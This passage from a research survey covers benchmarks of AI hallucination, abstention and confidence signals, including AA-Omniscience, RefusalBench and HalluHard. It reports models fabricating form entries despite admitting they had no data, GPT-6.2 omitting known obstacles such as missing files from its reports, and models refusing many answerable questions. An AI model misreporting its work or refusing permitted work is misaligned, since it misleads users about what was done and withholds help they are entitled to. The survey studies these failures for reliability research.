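GPT-5.5 admitted in 39 of 40 prose answers that it had no replies to go on, yet it filled in the strict form every time. The strict form offers no honest way to complete the sentiment field, so the 100% rate measures what GPT-5.5 does when honesty conflicts with the required format. Haiku wrote an explanation instead of the form in all 40 trials, which software expecting a completed form would treat as a crash.

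A second set of 20 customer support tickets shows how much the type of field matters. The tickets recorded details such as the priority and length of a call, but included no transcript. In the strict form, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer all 20 times. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text and it could write that none was available. All three Claude models refused to make anything up about the customer, including Sonnet, which had invented reactions to 90% of the social media posts. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models completed every field correctly.

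Adding an option to decline is a simple remedy for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but not for the open models. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that restricts their output to valid entries, including "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never chose that entry for the sentiment or left the themes or the quotation blank. Explicitly telling GPT-5.5 not to infer sentiment made no difference in the strict form, although Usman tried this only ten times per model.

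### Flawed source documents

Companies often connect a model to a search system that supplies documents for it to answer from. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models could answer from such documents and used other models to introduce flaws by 176 methods. The questions came from two collections, one with a single document per question and one with several. More than 30 models, most from 2023 to 2025, then had to answer or give a code for the reason they could not.

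The table gives the average share of flawed questions that the models answered when they should have refused:

| Flaw | Example | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be the British or the Dutch East India Company | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 11.5% | 56.9% |
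| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that does not exist | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | Two salaries are given, and the question asks for a city's average income | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Request for an opinion | Which painting is more beautiful, given only their sizes? | 9.5% | 33.3% |

Muhamed and colleagues' main figures look worse because they count a refusal as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. By that measure, the best scores were 73.0% with one document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). When a single document had the wrong level of detail for the question, models refused 94% of the time but chose the right reason code in only 8% of cases. They usually chose "missing information", which is understandable when a document has two salaries and the question needs thousands. The results with several documents are harder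 to excuse, since models answered more than half of the questions whose answer was missing.

Models also refused many questions they should have answered. Some of the altered questions had only a slight flaw that a careful reader could resolve, and models refused 34% of these when given one document and 46% when given several. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused in the single-document test, but refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

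Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal score only slightly, by less than one point.

### Puzzles with one example removed

Unanswerable questions usually differ from answerable ones in other ways too, as in SelfAware, so a model may abstain because of a question's style or difficulty. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed this confound in *Load-Bearing Context* by comparing each unsolvable puzzle with a solvable version of it. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must use them to work out the rules and translate new sentences.

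Each puzzle had two altered versions. One lacked an example chosen at random, and the other lacked the example whose removal affected the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Without that example, a solver can't learn the word, which two of the questions require. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was the only source of a word that some question required.

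The researchers told three models to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" where these were insufficient. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini 3 Flash on six and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. But the models had also abstained on the original versions of some of these puzzles, and excluding those cases lowers the counts to zero, two and 21. Of Claude's 21 abstentions, 10 followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so even its abstentions had little to do with how much damage a deletion did.

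These counts are by puzzle, but a deletion typically damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so the counts may miss a model that wrote "N/A" for one question and answered the rest. How many of the puzzles were unsolvable is also uncertain, because the researchers counted whole words, and a solver can sometimes reconstruct a missing word from its parts. Gemini, given the answer key, judged 33 of the 46 supposedly unsolvable versions to be unsolvable.

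In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. Gemini may have remembered some answers, because the organisers had published all the puzzles. But each model attempted each version only once, so some of these results could be due to chance. A score would also stay the same if the model had already got the question wrong before it was damaged.

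### Nonsense questions and usable falsehoods

Some newer models are much better at rejecting an absurd premise. BullshitBench, a test of 100 nonsense questions about subjects such as medicine, law and software, has covered more than 80 models. Until the third quarter of 2025, models accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Claude models then began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena, an organisation that compares models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series did far better than all others. It attributes this to specific training choices, because neither size nor reasoning explains the difference. Because all 100 questions are nonsense, the score does not measure whether a model also challenges sensible ones.

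Models are less likely to catch a false premise when it supplies the information needed to answer the question. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported claims to school mathematics problems. Suppose a problem is about how many apples Maria picked, and the question then asks what she earned, "given that she sells them at the market". Models tend to notice that the price is missing. If the question instead contains "given that she sells them for $2 each", they tend to calculate an answer, although nothing in the problem supports that price either.

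The paper concedes that this is a legitimate reading, because people normally accept what a questioner tells them. The models had no instruction to check the premise, so the result is better evidence of what they check by default than of what they can check. It still suggests that a test made only of questions with missing facts will overestimate how well a model catches false premises.

### Missing inputs at work

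In a longer task, abstaining completely is seldom the best response to a gap. If one of ten files is missing, a user would usually want the model to process the other nine and report the missing one. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that on two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles". The failure is thus closer to the ladder transcript than to ignorance, since the model encountered the gap but did not report it.

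Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's developer guide also suggests telling GPT-6.2 Astra to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and stop and ask when something blocks its work, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it.

### Judge error, hints and the cost of caution

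AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a free-text response counts as an abstention. This judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time and caught 83% of the true abstentions. Its accuracy evidently varies across datasets. If it caught 83% of abstentions on every dataset, even a model that always abstained would have a measured recall of only 83%, yet recall on some datasets was close to 100%. The human labels covered responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B but none from a reasoning model, so the judge's error rate on reasoning models' responses is unknown. The judge was also given whether each question called for abstention, which could have influenced its decisions.

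Even careful human judges would have to decide which responses count as abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked about web pages newer than the models' training data and counted "I don't know" separately from responses that denied the question's premise. Without a search tool, denials made up 32.4% of all responses to the unanswerable questions. Denying the premise is the right response to the question about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*. But a model that denies a recent event because it has never read about it makes a false statement, so a test that counts the denial as abstention rewards an error.

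The prompt also affects how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more when a general instruction told them to question unclear requests and to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Most users never write such an instruction, so scores obtained this way measure whether a model can find a flaw when told to look. Hints may also encourage needless refusals. RefusalBench gave models a list of reasons to refuse, and GPT-4o refused most of the answerable questions. It seldom refused answerable questions on AbstentionBench, which gave no such list by default. However, the answerable questions in RefusalBench also had slight flaws that made them harder.

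Some supposedly unanswerable questions become answerable for newer models. One AbstentionBench dataset contains questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024, and a model trained later may know those answers. A model may also answer correctly without the information supposedly needed. In *DeclineCraft*, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on the supposedly unanswerable questions, although its training data ended before any of the relevant pages appeared. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related criticism that most tests label a question "unanswerable" regardless of which model is being tested.

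Recent models can also miss many answerable questions by abstaining too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models tools for examining satellite images and asked them about changes on the ground. Twelve questions could not be answered from the evidence, and each model tried them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required it to recognise something, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

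On the 41 recognition questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the runs it answered. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the runs it answered. Across all runs, Astra was right 41% of the time and wrong 1%, while Sol was right 72% and wrong 20%. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, Astra scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.6 points.

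## Tests with obscure facts

The best response to a question about an obscure fact depends on what the model has learned, so a useful test counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released such a test, called AA-Omniscience.

### AA-Omniscience and its two measures

The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, one draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the final version specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models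 from many companies to make sure the questions were hard, so error rates on this test are probably well above those on everyday questions.

A typical question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The answer is Faulkner County. A model that lacks this fact can easily name another Arkansas county, and a reader cannot tell from the reply that it was a guess.

The models have no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the two main measures are

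$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that remain after correct answers are excluded.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its index is 40, and its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A second model gets 30 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 60. Its index is 20, but its hallucination rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. Yet both models are right on 75% of the questions they answer. The second has a lower hallucination rate because it gets fewer questions right and abstains on most of the rest.

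A very small model can therefore have the lowest rate. MiniCPM5-1B did, with 1%, on the leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that got one of 100 questions right and one wrong, and abstained on the rest, would have the same rate and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Each of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

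TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, meaning that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time instead of abstaining. High rates like this are also easy to misread as the share of all answers that were false.

### Scores since November 2025

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly, but their hallucination rates were higher, at 64% and 81% respectively.

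Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13, according to *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from the news site The Decoder. It was right on 53% of the questions but had a hallucination rate of 88%. In February 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lowered the rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The index rose to 33. These figures imply that the new model was right on about 55% of the questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from guessing less.

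Anthropic's models improved mainly by knowing more. Claude Fable 5 reached an index of 40 in June 2026 with a hallucination rate of 55%, about average at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The index can rise along with the hallucination rate because answering more questions raises a model's score if more than half of the extra answers are right.

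OpenAI's models began to abstain much more often. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. At a slightly lower effort setting, GPT-6 Astra led the original version of the test with an index of 44.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

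Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' new leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon is second with 11%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%, probably by confusing it with Argon. Tom's Hardware also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), but Carbon's first place is on the index, which is a different measure.

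Carbon's index and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 was right on 68%, more than any other model, but its index implies that it was wrong on 22%, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by 68 to 59. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

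Comparisons over the year are approximate even within the original version, because Artificial Analysis changed the grading model twice. After the second change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of that index at the time, so its own scores could have changed more. Still, a change of grader is very unlikely to explain drops of about 40 points in the hallucination rate.

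### Knowing more and abstaining more

Accuracy and willingness to abstain can vary widely and independently of each other. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly but differed by 17 points in hallucination rate, and Gemini's hallucination rate fell by 38 points while its accuracy hardly changed. Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had a better index than the larger and newer Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

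The independence is not complete. A cautious model declines some questions it would have answered correctly, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. Closed-book accuracy, measured without documents or search, therefore depends on both what a model knows and how readily it answers. A model could avoid losing most of these correct answers only if it could tell which of its guesses were right.

### Invented items and obscure real ones

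Models seem to recognise some gaps in their knowledge more easily than others. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers with identically worded questions about invented ones, with 50 questions in each group. The real artworks were by little-known artists and had been shown in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but made up details about the real ones.

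Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often has some. Suppose the training data includes a paper's title in two reference lists but not the paper itself. The title indicates the subject, and the model has learned what papers on that subject usually contain. It might have a 20% chance of guessing which dataset the researchers used, so guessing raises its expected score under right-or-wrong grading. If the paper doesn't exist, no dataset can be correct, and guessing can't improve the score.

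Partial familiarity is therefore the worst case. The model has learned enough to produce a plausible answer but too little to produce a reliable one, and training may have rewarded it for guessing. Facts that appear only once in the training data, which the singleton rate counts, are often partly familiar in this way. The resulting errors are also hard to catch. A user who looks up an obscure paper will find that it exists and may then trust the model's false details about it, whereas a search for an invented paper will find nothing.

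This explanation is plausible but untested, since Fan and colleagues did not measure how often the training data mentioned each item or examine what inside the network makes a name seem familiar. The invented titles may also have looked less natural than the real ones. Whatever the cause, a model that passes a test with made-up animals or medicines may still invent facts about rare real ones.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning switched on, especially on the obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after reasoning training is therefore not universal.

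### What changes when models can search

A model with web search can look up many facts it has not learned. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so it has little room left to distinguish between models that can search.

The main part of HalluHard is much harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model then picks out individual claims, finds the sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead counts responses that use packages or functions that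 don't exist.

In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Someone who checked only that the reference was real would have missed the error.

The table gives the share of claims, or of responses for programming, that the judge marked as hallucinations:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
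|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are not comparable with AA-Omniscience's, because HalluHard's are shares of the claims a model made, while AA-Omniscience's are shares of the responses that were not correct. HalluHard's rates also include some claims that may be true but that the cited source does not support. The judge can also be wrong. On about 120 claims from ten responses about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

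Search prevented most faulty references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that sees only a title and summary may have just enough information to produce a plausible but false detail, much as it does with an obscure paper in its training data. Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which may partly explain its lower rate of unsupported claims.

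Closed-book tests miss these errors because they never give a model a source to misread. They also underestimate what a model can find by searching. The knowledge they measure still matters, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol. A model without knowledge of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

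Recognising a gap in knowledge is also more useful when a model can search, because an overconfident model may not search at all. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku could work well with tools. It answered only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, among the lowest at launch. AA-Omniscience gives no points for "I don't know", but in a system with search, that response can prompt a search that finds the right answer.

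Tests with single questions also cannot measure how errors build up over a conversation. In HalluHard's questions on law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and 3–20% of the incorrect references from a model's first response reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building a whole program to fixing one function.

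## Signals of not knowing: stated confidence, probabilities and activations

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. In AbstentionBench's ladder problem, the model's reasoning contained a warning that its final answer left out. Warnings could also come from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, or its activations, which are the numbers passed between the network's layers.

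Researchers often grade such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC does not imply good calibration. If a model gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 95%, its AUROC would be 1, but a user who took the figures literally would trust the wrong answers too.

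### Stated confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and measured the probability it gave to "true". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

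Those measures relied on token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer reveal, so later studies often ask the model for a figure. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some needed calculation, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

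$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

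The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.21, worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. A score just above 0.1875 therefore wouldn't show that a model was miscalibrated. But a perfectly calibrated model can never score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite, which did, was certainly miscalibrated. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated about 25%, so their stated confidence reflected that they were guessing.

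*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a harder task. When the relevant evidence was buried, the models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100 and only 15 with one below 50. The models were overconfident, since they routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often than that. The counts of wrong answers alone would not prove this, because even a calibrated model that stated 90% confidence on 1,000 questions would get about 100 of them wrong.

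A model's stated confidence may partly measure how likely it is to give its answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models were told only afterwards that they could either give their answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

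Some of that gap could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some threshold, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. So a stated confidence of 90% partly reflects a disposition to stand by the answer, whether or not it is right. This interpretation is less secure for reasoning models, because their token probabilities at the moment of answering are a poorer measure of the evidence for an answer.

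### Why a high probability does not mean familiarity

Generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher probability than the kind of data they were trained on, so low probability may not be a reliable sign of unfamiliar text. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports this result for images. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers varied less from pixel to pixel, and the models gave high likelihoods to such smooth images in general.

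A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is still less than one in $10^{22}$, while the sequences with roughly 60 heads are so numerous that together they account for nearly all outcomes. So an item can have a high likelihood even if the source rarely produces items like it.

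In text, bland or repetitive passages can have a high likelihood for the same reason. A question about an invented person may consist almost entirely of common words, and a false answer may be a more probable sentence than the true one, as when GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl". A low probability is also ambiguous, because a model may assign a fact a high total probability but divide it among many ways of stating that fact.

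Probabilities are more informative when they are used to compare fixed options for the same question. In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests of models without reasoning, probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68.

### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found a way around differences in wording, which they described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A model answers the same question several times, often ten, with some randomness. Another language model then compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. Adding up the probabilities within each group $c$ gives $p(c)$, and the semantic entropy is

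$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

Suppose someone asks when a small bridge opened, and the model gives ten answers, each worded differently. Five give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1929. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

If all ten answers had given 1932, they would form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy would be 0. Entropy calculated from the wordings would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, in both cases, so it could not distinguish uncertainty about the year from differences in phrasing. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would form three groups, giving a semantic entropy of 1.10 and a clear sign of uncertainty.

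The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If the bridge opened in 1932 but all ten answers give 1934, the entropy is again 0. The model might have learned the wrong year from its training text or confused the bridge with a more famous one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

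### Features for familiar names

Activations can be measured in a single pass through the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found some features that were active when a model could recall facts about a film, city, song or athlete, and others that were active when it could not. Strengthening the "known" features made a chat model invent facts about unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" features made it refuse to answer questions about known ones. They had found these features in the model before post-training, so post-training probably adapted an existing mechanism.

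Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features that favour declining to answer questions are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, because the invented name does not activate the features that would suppress the default.

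Suppression can also happen when the model lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues think that his familiar name switched off the default even though the model could not recall any of his papers. This would also explain why models in the HalluHard experiment made up details about obscure but real papers more readily than about invented ones. The explanation is partial and based on one model from 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

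### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They reduced the choice to one number, calculated from the scores for the first token of the response:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ for input $x$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the full response answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

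The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ has questions without a definite answer, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not answer them. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91.

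Declining answerable questions was about as common as the error in the paper's title, hallucinating instead of abstaining. On the test questions, the sign of the margin favoured answering 30% of the unanswerable questions and declining 32% of the answerable ones. Across all questions, Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest error rate on unanswerable questions, at 11%, but the sign favoured declining 45% of the answerable ones.

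To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 promising components per model. These were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An algorithm adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then repeated this twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. A component counted as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

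The components that promote committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that a tendency to answer builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

Their interventions only partly support this account. Removing the abstention-promoting components had the expected effect, switching 17.1% of questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the commitment-promoting components also reduced abstention, switching 31.7% from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the commitment-promoting components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than simply pushing towards an answer.

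The label "abstention-promoting" can also mislead, because the gating method classifies components by whether they add more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones gets this label, although it pushes towards an answer in both cases.

Strengthening the components mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Tripling the output of those that promote answering reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions, but raised answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Tripling the output of those that promote abstention reduced answers to unanswerable questions to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions to 41.5%. The total error rate hardly changed, as if the models had moved their threshold for answering without getting better at judging when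 to answer.

Amplifying the components that promote answering to 100 or 1,000 times their normal strength almost eliminated needless abstentions, but when the components that promote abstention were amplified as much, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstention signal is inherently weaker. However, such extreme amplification overwhelms everything else in the network, so the result may have little bearing on normal operation.

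They also trained a small classifier on the contributions of the individual components. Its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply the following average error rates:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Unanswerable questions answered: classifier | Answerable questions declined: margin | Answerable questions declined: classifier |
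|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

The classifier prevented most unsupported answers on KUQ but few on SQuAD 2.0, and it allowed more of them on MuSiQue. Much of its overall gain came from answering questions that the margin would have declined.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only about 0.53 in the same comparison. One likely reason is that ten abstentions have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers, not unanswerable questions.

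Some of the errors are debatable. The paper presents two cases of a model answering without support. In one, the passage says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question is whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This corrects the false premise, but it counts as an answer because it doesn't begin with an abstaining token. In the other, the question is whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, and a tentative yes seems reasonable.

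### What a probe can read, and what the model knows

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained one on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right. It used the activations between the end of the model's reasoning and the start of its answer. They compared it with the model's stated confidence on that dataset and three others. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

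| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 66.1 | 7.5 |

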